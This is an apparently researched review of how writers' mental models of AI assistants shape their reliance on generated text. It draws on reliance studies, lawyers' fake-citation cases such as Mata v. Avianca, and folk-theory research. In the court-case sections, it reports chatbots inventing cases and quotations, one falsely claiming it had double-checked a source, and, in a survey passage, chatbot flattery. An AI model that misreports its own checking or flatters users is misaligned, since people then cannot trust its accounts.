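# Mental models of AI writing assistants: how they affect reliance on generated text and the checking of it

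## Mental models, trust and reliance: the terms and how they are measured

An AI writing assistant is a program that generates text for a person to use in a document, such as the next sentence of an email, a cover letter or a whole report. The text is usually fluent and often right, but it sometimes contains mistakes that the writer needs to catch before sending it on. Whether writers look for mistakes, and where they look, depends partly on what they think the assistant is. Someone who thinks of it as a generator of likely words has much more reason to look up the sources it names than someone who thinks of it as a reference work. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use machines, call such an idea of a tool a mental model, and they have begun to test how mental models affect what writers do with generated text.

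### How an assistant produces text

Current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to compute how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Starting from a text called the prompt, the program picks one of the likely words, adds it and repeats the calculation. Nothing in this process compares a sentence with the facts, although some products add a web search or other tools. Because the program picks among several likely words, the same prompt can produce a different text on the next try. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out that this variation complicates checking and that the systems often fabricate information, including the sources cited in a response.

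Writers commonly use this technology in three forms, one of which is the suggestion inside an editor. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of this kind. When the writer presses the Tab key, the software sends up to 4,000 tokens of the document's recent text to an OpenAI language model, which returns 15 candidate continuations. The software removes duplicates and blocked content, then picks five of the remainder at random and displays them. The writer inserts one or carries on typing. The writer can also enter instructions in a separate box, such as "mention my sales experience", which the software puts before the document's text when it sends both to the model.

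In a chat window, the writer types a request, and the conversation so far serves as the prompt. The reply appears outside the document, so the writer has to copy in whatever she wants to keep. An agent takes a task instead of a passage, runs the language model many times, often with searches and file operations in between, and returns a whole document.

The form matters for checking because it determines how much text the writer receives at once. A ten-word suggestion takes a few seconds to read. Passi and colleagues note that handling a full draft takes more mental effort than reviewing autocomplete suggestions, and users often treat the fluency, length and speed of the output as signs that it is accurate. An agent adds a further difficulty because the writer may have seen none of the steps that led to the document.

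### Mental models and folk theories

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, trace the idea of a mental model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that their predictions can guide decisions. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that gives the right tides even though it looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Johnson-Laird's own theory came more than 25 years later and concerned language and reasoning. In this theory, people understand a description by building a model of the situation, and they draw conclusions from what holds in the model. They keep the model in working memory while they think a problem through.

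People's models of devices last longer and are much messier. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished a device from two accounts of it. Designers and teachers invent a conceptual model, which is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. Users piece together a mental model from using the device. This is an internal, usually partial picture of what a system does and how it works, which they use to predict its behaviour. Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and found their understanding "surprisingly meager". They forgot details of devices they had not used for a while, and they confused similar devices with one another. Many also had trouble "running" their models, meaning working out in their heads what would happen next.

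A device's design can give people a wrong mental model of how it works. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) describes a refrigerator with two controls, one labelled for the freezer and the other for the fresh food. The refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so any adjustment for one compartment also affected the other. From the labels, though, anyone would conclude that each control set the temperature of its own compartment. Norman argues more generally that people can operate things by rote as long as they work, but need a good model when something goes wrong.

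The comparison with writing assistants is only partly reassuring. The refrigerator's owner noticed a problem because the food was too cold. A language model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones, so nothing may prompt the writer to think about how the tool works.

People also pick up mental models from advertisements, articles, manuals and each other. A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology that lay users build from experience, hearsay and analogy, such as "It looks the answer up in a huge database." The two terms overlap, but people can state a folk theory and pass it on, whereas a mental model also includes expectations they have never put into words. Citing earlier research, Passi and colleagues report that users' mental models of generative systems form early and have long-term effects.

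Rismani and colleagues distinguish functional from structural mental models, following research on recommender systems. A functional mental model is knowledge of what the assistant does and how to use it. In their editor, for example, this includes knowing that suggestions appear when the writer presses Tab, not when she merely stops typing. A structural mental model includes this knowledge and also covers how the assistant produces its text, for example that a suggestion is a likely continuation of the last sentence in the editor, or that software filters the model's candidates before displaying any.

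A writer who knows the functional fact can work out how to get a suggestion. If she knows the structural fact, she can work out that a suggested sentence about her years in customer service is a guess from the surrounding words, unless she has typed in that information herself. Whether people draw this second inference has to be tested, and Rismani and colleagues ran an experiment comparing writers with the two kinds of model.

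### What an acceptance rate hides

Trust is the belief or attitude that the assistant's output is good enough to use. Reliance is the behaviour of using that output, whether or not the user trusts it. The two often go together, but a writer with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in a paragraph she distrusts, and another may think a paragraph is excellent but rewrite it because it does not sound like him.

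Researchers measure trust and reliance separately, because a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of behaviour. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked participants after the task how much they had trusted the AI, and measured reliance by counting their actions. They also mention an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

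The record of behaviour needs care too. Four terms describe what can happen when output arrives:

- Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong or unsuitable.
- Underreliance is rejecting output that is sound and would have helped.
- Appropriate reliance is accepting sound output and rejecting or correcting flawed output.
- Oversight is noticing, questioning and correcting problems in generated text before it is used.

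Suppose an assistant offers 100 suggestions, 80 sound and 20 flawed. Writer A accepts 76 of the sound ones and 16 of the flawed ones, Writer B accepts 60 and 4, and Writer C accepts 48 and 16.

| | Writer A | Writer B | Writer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall acceptance (of 100) | 92% | 64% | 64% |
| Overreliance: flawed suggestions accepted (of 20) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Underreliance: sound suggestions rejected (of 80) | 5% | 25% | 40% |
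| Flawed share of everything accepted | 17% | 6% | 25% |

B and C have identical acceptance rates, yet C let through four times as many flawed suggestions. A company that logs only how often users click "accept" cannot tell B from C. It also cannot tell whether A's 92% reflects a good assistant or a careless writer, because the rate mixes responses to sound text with responses to flawed text.

The last row of the table shows what Rismani and colleagues call the error ratio, the share of accepted suggestions that contain an error. It is easy to confuse with overreliance. The error ratio is the right figure for judging how much of the accepted text is bad, but it can mislead as a measure of how well a writer filters suggestions. A and C each accepted 16 of the 20 flawed suggestions, but C's error ratio is higher (25% against 17%) only because C rejected more good ones.

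Researchers can calculate overreliance only if they know which outputs were flawed. They usually use planted errors, which are mistakes put into AI output to see whether users catch them. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a simulated AI that suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. They set it to be right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. They chose four exits because a participant who guesses at random will then agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if there were only two. An overreliance figure is therefore hard to interpret without the rate that chance alone would produce.

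Passi and colleagues identify two assumptions behind most reliance research that fit generated text badly: that somebody knows in advance whether the output is correct, and that the output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. A generated paragraph may have four accurate sentences and one false one. Under the definitions above, whether accepting it is overreliance depends on what the writer does next. If she then corrects the false sentence, she has relied on the paragraph appropriately, but a researcher who logged only acceptances would count this as overreliance.

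Researchers can also look at edits. Rismani and colleagues counted the characters a writer deleted within the first 20 recorded edits after accepting a suggestion. This count captures quick repairs but will miss many of the corrections a careful writer makes when rereading the whole letter at the end.

Passi and colleagues also discuss a proposal to judge reliance by the odds at the time instead of by the outcome, which researchers call a strategy-graded view as opposed to an outcome-graded one. If a person gets 60% of some kind of question right and the AI gets 99.999% right, then an unsure person who follows the AI has acted sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong. This view depends on the user's mental model, because the user has to know which tasks the assistant is good at. The drawback for writing is that a reader who comes across a false claim in a published report is no better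 off for learning that the writer relied on the AI sensibly, so oversight still has to consider the outcome.

### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept AI output without checking it are making a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. Other explanations point to cognitive bias or misplaced trust, which makes overreliance sound close to inevitable. In the strategic account, a person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or simply rely on the AI. The first two take time and mental effort but help the person get correct answers and the benefits that follow. People lean towards whichever strategy seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. If so, they should check more when an error would have worse consequences for them or when checking gets easier.

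They tested this in five studies with 731 participants in total. In the first, some people received only the suggested exit, and their overreliance was higher in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10, as expected if the effort of checking puts people off. Others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where following a coloured line is far less work than solving the puzzle. Overreliance went up again when the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"). In another study, they paid 114 people a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and overreliance was lower in the 50-cent half.

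This is decent evidence that effort and stakes affect checking, but it doesn't show how mental models affect it. Because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to hold trust constant, they gave no information about the AI's accuracy and never varied what participants believed about how it worked. The participants were also crowdworkers doing a low-stakes puzzle, which some of them enjoyed. The researchers say they do not know how far the results carry over to open-ended generation, where there is often no single correct answer.

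A simple rule shows where a mental model would enter the calculation. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it does not come from their paper. A writer checks a passage when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error as the writer believes it to be, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if the error gets through and c is the cost of checking. Say that a check finds 80% of errors (d = 0.8), that an error would cost half an hour to put right later (L = 30 minutes) and that the check takes one minute (c = 1). A writer who believes that 2% of such passages contain an error expects to save 0.02 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.48 minutes by checking. That is less than the minute it costs, so she moves on. A writer who believes the figure is 10% expects to save 2.4 minutes, and checks. The tipping point is a little above 4%. Both writers have the same assistant, the same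 deadline and the same skill, and they differ only in p.

Besides setting an overall p, a mental model shapes where the writer expects errors. Someone who pictures the assistant as a clumsy typist will set p high for spelling and close to zero for facts. She may proofread carefully but never open a source. Her check has a tiny d for the errors that matter, since an invented reference reads as smoothly as a real one. If p is 0.10 for references and d is 0.05 for rereading, the expected saving is 0.15 minutes, so rereading is a waste of time as a way of catching invented references. Looking the reference up might raise d to 0.95, but if that takes five minutes, the expected saving of 2.85 minutes still falls short. The search is clearly worthwhile only when L is higher. If L is 300 minutes, for example, the expected saving is 28.5 minutes.

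Another problem is that a writer can follow the rule for every claim in a long document and still be likely to miss an error. Suppose an agent returns a report with 40 factual claims and the writer believes, correctly, that each has a 2% chance of being wrong. With the earlier figures for d, L and c, no single claim is worth a minute's check. But if the errors are independent, the report has about a 55% chance of containing at least one. Whether that is acceptable depends on L, which writers do not always know in advance.

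People do not calculate expected loss this way, and some of their checking has little to do with it. The calculator users whom Norman observed pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Some did so knowing that the extra presses were unnecessary. Norman thought the habit made some sense, because a single rule that works on every calculator saves the user from remembering how each one differs. A writer may likewise reread everything, or nothing, out of a habit she formed with other software before she had any view about language models. In that case, changing her estimate of p would have little effect on how much she checks.

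The rule also depends on errors being definite, so that a check either finds them or misses them. This is true of misspelled names and invented sources, but not of many flaws in prose, such as an apology that sounds insincere, an argument that leans too far to one side, or a cover letter that could have come from any applicant. Two competent editors may disagree about whether there is anything to fix, and then neither p nor d has a clear value. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, observe that research on overreliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. For open-ended writing they instead measure adoption, which is how much of the assistant's wording, structure, content or sentiment carries over into the writer's text. Adoption can be high even when every sentence is correct.

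## Lawyers who filed invented cases: a chatbot taken for a search engine

An invented court case is an unambiguous error that a lawyer with access to a legal database can discover in minutes. Lawyers have still cited invented cases in court filings hundreds of times. Judges then ask them how it happened, often under oath, so court records sometimes contain the lawyers' own accounts of what they thought the tool was.

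### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had practised for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used for work.

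Schwartz later said in a sworn declaration that he had understood ChatGPT to be a highly sophisticated search engine that answered in ordinary language from publicly available information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes the declaration at length. At the hearing he called ChatGPT "a super search engine". This was a folk theory based on what he had heard from his college-aged children and read in articles.

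According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue" that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The reply supported the argument in general terms and cited no cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced names, citations and summaries each time. A database search for decisions that support a weak argument may return nothing, which can alert a lawyer to the weakness, but Schwartz never got an empty result. When he asked for the full decisions, ChatGPT gave him what it labelled a "brief excerpt", and he assumed that it was picking out the relevant passages.

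Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, though his testimony does not make clear whether he did this before the first filing or only before the next. He remembered thinking that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access.

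In April Judge Castel ordered the lawyers to produce copies of the cases. Schwartz found two of them on Fastcase, which was broadly consistent with the idea that ChatGPT was a search engine. He asked ChatGPT for the other six, and LoDuca filed the partial texts it produced. Those texts had flaws that a careful reader would have noticed. The *Varghese* text begins with a claim over one man's death, then describes a different man who was refused boarding on a flight to New York. It breaks off without a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

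Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that it was available on the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his first affidavit, he suggested that this answer had reassured him before he filed. In his later declaration, he said he had asked only after 4 May, when the court threatened sanctions (penalties for misconduct) and he already suspected the answer. If the later account is true, the exchange did not influence the filing. The attempted checks that mattered were his requests for the text of the decisions, which he had also sent to ChatGPT.

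On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He jointly fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to every judge named as having written one of the invented decisions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He based his finding largely on what the lawyers did after they had been warned, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

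### Why the attempted check was worthless

A search engine may return a document that is irrelevant, out of date or full of mistakes, but somebody wrote that document before the search began. Schwartz's behaviour makes some sense if he took ChatGPT for a search engine. Asking it for the full text of a case would then be like clicking on a result, and asking whether the case was real would be like running the search again. Failing to find the case elsewhere would only mean that the other database was smaller. The New York Times reported from the hearing that Schwartz said he had believed ChatGPT had greater reach than the standard databases.

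ChatGPT, as he used it, did none of this. It continued the conversation, which already contained the case names it had invented. Its reply about *Varghese* included the words "upon double-checking". Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything. People asked whether they are sure often say they have checked, so a model trained on human text will tend to produce that answer too.

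The false belief also weakened the one independent check that Schwartz made. Suppose, for illustration, that a database holds 95% of real published decisions and none of the invented ones. A search is then 20 times as likely to fail for an invented case as for a real one (100% against 5%). A lawyer who starts out thinking that 20% of a chatbot's cases are invented should, after one failed search, put the chance that this case is invented at 83%. A lawyer who takes the chatbot for a search engine might start at 0.1% and, after the same failed search, should reach only 2%. He will reasonably conclude that the case is real but hard to find.

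That excuse soon becomes implausible, however. Avianca's lawyers had also failed to find the cases, and Schwartz testified that he took the April orders to mean that the court had too. If the three searches were independent, even the lawyer who started with a 0.1% suspicion that the cases were invented should have reached 29% after the second search and 89% after the third. Real searches overlap, so these figures are too high, but the rise helps to explain why Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz had suspected nothing until May.

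The idea that a chatbot is a search engine has since become partly true, which may make it harder to give up. Many legal research products now retrieve documents, then use a language model to write an answer from them. These products still produce false material, at a rate of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A link to a source makes checking faster, but the lawyer still has to open the source and read it.

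### The count in 2026

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. It had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, about 90% of them decisions issued that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted the American entries that involve a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. More entries, 885 in all, involve people representing themselves.

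The quarterly number of new cases may have peaked. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research by a legal scholar showing that the worldwide number of cases with AI-generated errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The running total can still rise as long as new cases appear.

These are only the failures that somebody caught. Charlotin says he does not track the wider universe of fake citations, and nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now write with AI, so neither the rise nor the fall translates into an error rate. A worse gap for the study of mental models is that the database omits lawyers who looked up every case, whether they took ChatGPT for a search engine or checked because they understood the tool. Without them, the database cannot show how much a false belief raises the chance of filing an invented case. Most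 entries also do not identify the tool. Vaquill found that field marked "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

### Does ignorance still explain it?

In 2023 Willison hoped that the Mata story would spread and "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, says that too many attorneys still do not understand the technology's limits, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But the 2026 decisions include lawyers who had been told in concrete terms that their tool invents things.

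In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, which a federal judge in Louisiana decided in May 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer had the chatbot Claude draft a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who discovered invented quotations. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), the lawyer pointed out the errors to Claude, left it to correct them, and filed the second version without reviewing it. That version contained more false quotations. Judge Jerry Edwards fined him $1,000 and wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", adding that this lawyer had known the risks anyway.

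The Straits Times adds that, according to the order, the lawyer had believed the output was accurate. He could have believed this and still known the risks if his error was narrower than Schwartz's. He knew that Claude could invent a quotation, but he seems to have assumed that it would stop once someone pointed out the problem, as a junior colleague would. A model without the text of the original decision can only replace one plausible quotation with another. Vaquill describes a different belief in *United States v. Farris*, an appeal decided in April 2026, in which the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product from the company behind Westlaw. The judges warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool. Both lawyers needed to know that a correction or a familiar brand was no substitute for looking up the source, which a general warning that chatbots make mistakes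 would not have told them.

Other cases are explained by delegation rather than by beliefs about AI. In 2023, LoDuca wrongly assumed that the work of Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, was reliable. In a 2026 Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and criticised the practice of acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel, who appear in court on behalf of colleagues from elsewhere. Judges delegate too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi court order, drafted by a law clerk with an AI tool, that contained an invented precedent and fictitious witnesses. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took the litigation away from the judge who had issued the order.

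In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covered two proceedings where lawyers had cited fictitious cases, the English High Court put part of the responsibility on heads of chambers and law firm partners. The judges decided against contempt proceedings but told these leaders to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone in their organisation understands their duties when using AI. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that in future hearings the court will ask whether they have done so.

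The evidence for time pressure is weaker. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's database shows time pressure making the problem worse, but *Mata* is a poor example because Schwartz had obtained an extra month for his brief. Habit is a plausible explanation, though hard to prove from court records. Lawyers have long worked with drafts in which a complete citation nearly always led to a real decision, even if not a helpful one. Charlotin notes that citations follow a fixed format, which makes them easy for a language model to imitate, and that no lawyer knows all past cases.

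Lawyers' own explanations deserve some suspicion, because ignorance can be a legal defence. A judge who raises the question of sanctions on his own initiative, as Castel did, must find bad faith and not just foolishness, so the lawyer has a strong reason to say he didn't know. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) quotes a 2026 Alabama decision, *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, in which the judge found that a lawyer had intentionally misled the court and "changed his stories when it suits him". Charlotin lists a New York lawyer who blamed viruses and malware. Schwartz's account has better support than most, since his chat history reads like a series of database queries and dates from before he was in trouble, although someone who knew the risk could have typed the same words.

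On balance, the plain ignorance Schwartz described explains fewer of the lawyers' cases in 2026 than in 2023. Narrower false beliefs and delegating work without checking it fit the recent decisions better. People who represent themselves may be different, because they have no professional training in checking citations and often have no access to a legal database.

### What the law asks of the human reviewer

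Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a court paper responsible for it. By signing, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". LoDuca broke the rule because he made no inquiry, regardless of what he knew about ChatGPT. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case cannot be found may not keep relying on it. Judge Edwards said in *Brooks* that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite and so confirm that those authorities exist. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to court rules that requires filings to verify this expressly.

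A duty in this form requires the lawyer to read the cases whatever his mental model of the tool. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as Vaquill quotes it, is more flexible and lets the level of verification depend on the tool and the task. To apply that standard, a lawyer needs a fairly accurate idea of what the tool does, which Schwartz lacked.

The European Union's AI Act uses human review for another purpose, as a condition for exempting publishers from disclosing AI-generated text. Under Article 50(4), those who use an AI system to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. They are exempt if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, according to the wording reproduced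 in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises in fighting crime. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and publishers must meet both conditions to be exempt, as netzstrategen's *AI Content Disclosure* explains. A brief that argues one client's case to a judge would rarely count as such a text, but a news article or a council's page on air quality could.

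The wording does not say how thorough the review must be. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard paraphrases it as "meaningful" human review, a word the article does not use. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, found that the European Commission's draft guidelines interpreted the exception narrowly, and the European Commission (2026) gave the exception its own section in the guidelines of 20 July. Under the bare wording, an editor who reviewed a generated news article as LoDuca did, reading for flow and large grammatical errors, could claim that a human had reviewed it. Readers would then see no label, even though nobody had checked the article against its sources.

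## Interview and survey studies of how people think chatbots work

Court records show only what people who got into trouble believed about chatbots. To find out what other users believe, researchers interview them, ask them to draw diagrams, show them sample conversations or send them questionnaires. Some participants in these studies shared the lawyer's belief that a chatbot works like a search engine, and the studies also found several other beliefs. Few of the researchers also recorded what people did with the text that chatbots generated.

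Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people who had used chatbots before. Each participant used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to book a hotel in New York, with prompts and fake personal details from the researchers, and drew a diagram of where the information went. The researchers sorted the answers into four mental models that differ in the chatbot's role. In the "Representation" model, for example, the chatbot stands for its parent company. ChatGPT used another company's booking service, while Gemini used Google's own. Participants had a simpler and more uniform picture of the ChatGPT arrangement and trusted it more.

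Wang and colleagues attribute the extra trust to the simpler mental model. Twenty-one interviews are weak evidence for that, and the study was about personal data. Someone may trust a chatbot with her address and still doubt the sources it cites. But the study is a useful warning that people can feel comfortable with a system without having a detailed idea of how it works.

### Five common beliefs

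*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains what is true in each of six popular ideas about these systems and what mistakes each idea causes. The paper is an analysis and has no figures on how many people hold each idea. Lin also cites Li, Kim and Lou (2026), who used focus groups to reconstruct laypeople's folk theories of chatbots and showed how those theories shaped the way people interacted with chatbots.

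The table below applies a similar approach to writing. The last column is inferred from each belief, because these studies did not measure whether people with one belief check less than people with another.

| Belief about the chatbot | What it predicts correctly | What it gets wrong about generated prose | Check that seems needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine or database | The text draws on a huge amount of existing writing | Every source and quotation exists somewhere | Looking up a source to see whether it exists |
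| A person who understands | Requests in ordinary language work | Confident wording is a sign of knowledge | Confirming a claim elsewhere once the chatbot has repeated it |
| A statistical text machine | Some plausible statements are inventions | Everything is guesswork, even if the product has searched for documents | Opening a linked source, on the assumption that it is fake |
| A neutral tool | The program has no personal stake in the document | The wording and emphasis have no slant | Comparing the draft with an opposing account |
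| A pupil who learns from correction | A correction can change later replies in the same conversation | The mistake will not come back | Looking again for a kind of error already pointed out |

**A search engine or database.** In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), four interviewees described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data. Participants thought it had access to digitised books and perhaps internet forums, but were unsure about subscription journals. Unlike a database, which can return only what it holds, a language model can write a convincing summary of an article whose text it never had. Knowing which journals it has access to would therefore not tell the writer whether the summary is sound.

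A related idea is that chatbots paste together passages from their training data. Lin finds signs of this idea in publishers' rules for authors, including a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that a model "may have reproduced substantial text from other sources". Models do sometimes reproduce text word for word, but Lin argues that such warnings distract from more common problems, such as paraphrasing an argument without crediting its source. An author who thinks chatbots only copy text may run a draft through a plagiarism checker, get a clean result and check no further.

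Few people say outright that a chatbot is a person, but many feel some resemblance. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 45% said the interaction felt slightly human-like, 36% moderately, 5% completely and 12% not at all.

In seven focus groups held in late 2023 for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), 30 American technology workers had several competing ideas of what "humanlike" meant. The paper also cites psychological research suggesting that people attribute human qualities to machines automatically, even after someone has explained the difference. A writer can therefore know that she is using a program and still react to a confident paragraph as she would to a confident colleague. With a colleague,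 that reaction is often reasonable, because people who write fluently about a contract have usually read it.

The belief that a chatbot is a statistical text machine is the closest to how a language model works, and it should make a writer suspicious of names, dates and references. Lin objects that it describes only one part of the product. A company may connect the model to a search tool or a calculator, and the answer then depends on what those return. Someone who has learned that chatbots are "just autocomplete" may throw away a correct paragraph with a working link to its source, which is underreliance.

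Some people also think that a chatbot can only produce the average of the internet. Lin replies that bland output depends partly on the prompt and on settings the company chose. A writer who thinks the chatbot can't do better might accept a generic cover letter.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed commercial agendas, intrusive questions and an overconfident tone, but they often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Writers probably notice manipulation less often than the study implies, because they normally see one reply with no neutral version beside it.

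Flattery harms a writer who asks whether her draft is any good, because if she takes the praise for a neutral assessment, she has no reason to ask a human reader. Slant can also come from training. Lin describes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which in its official app refuses political questions or gives answers that follow the party line. Independent groups retrained the published model to answer the same questions, so the slant was in the model itself and not just in a filter added to it.

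**A pupil who learns from correction.** Within one conversation, a correction often has an effect because it becomes part of the text that the model continues, but the model itself does not change. Some products store notes about the user and reuse them later, so it is hard to know what will carry over to the next document. The belief that the model learns from correction fits the lawyer in *Brooks*, but one court case cannot show how many users share it.

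### How the beliefs form

People form their ideas of a chatbot partly from the text it produces. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) proposes that the authoritative style of false output may invite trust or shallow reading, but its argument is conceptual and it reports no measurements. The evidence for an effect of phrasing is firmer. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-like features, such as a voice, an empathic tone or the word "I", made a system seem more accurate and less risky even though the facts in its answers were no better. That research measured what people thought of the system, so it is only an inference that they also check its answers less.

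People's beliefs about chatbots also depend on how others describe them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched videos presenting language models as companions believed more strongly than other participants that the models could have intentions or remember things. A follow-up with 604 participants produced the same result. It also tested whether the videos changed how far people relied on a model's answers to factual questions, and the paper describes these effects as "nuanced". This is the most direct test of whether a message about chatbots changes both belief and reliance, and the effect on belief was clearer.

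Slogans spread in a similar way. Lin notes that "a blurry JPEG of the Web" started as an analogy with image compression, and that "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of large models. Both became folk theories when people repeated them as complete explanations. Employers can also pass on a theory. One interviewee in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* worked for a company with its own version of ChatGPT, where staff learned to use it for tasks like finding information about a specific drug. An employee trained this way has good reason to think of the chatbot as a search engine.

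A product's name may also influence expectations. People who see a chatbot as the representative of its parent company could judge its text by their opinion of the company, as the lawyer in *Farris* seems to have done with a legal publisher's product. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and a proper test would put different names on identical output.

Advice about prompting is especially hard to evaluate from personal experience, because the same prompt can produce a good text one day and a bad one the next. Suppose an assistant gets all the references right in 70% of drafts, and a colleague recommends adding "do not invent sources" to the prompt. Even if the phrase has no effect, a writer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it appear to work. If three writers each try it once, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them gets a clean draft and can honestly recommend it to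 others. Some prompting advice does help, but a writer would need to compare many drafts with and without a given phrase to find out whether it does.

In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) mention a study in which novices trying to read unfamiliar data visualisations tended to stick with a mistaken first interpretation. Writers may likewise keep a mistaken first idea of how a chatbot works, since few of the chatbot's errors would force them to abandon it.

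### What people infer from one good answer

Nobody can test a chatbot on every task, so users try a few and guess how well it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

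For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This was reasonable, since an answer about physics is little evidence of how a question about Japanese literature will be answered. The researchers then concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's minds, so the full collection does not show how often people generalise in ordinary use. It does show that they generalise in consistent ways, because a program trained on the examples could predict from the wording of the two questions whether an estimate would change.

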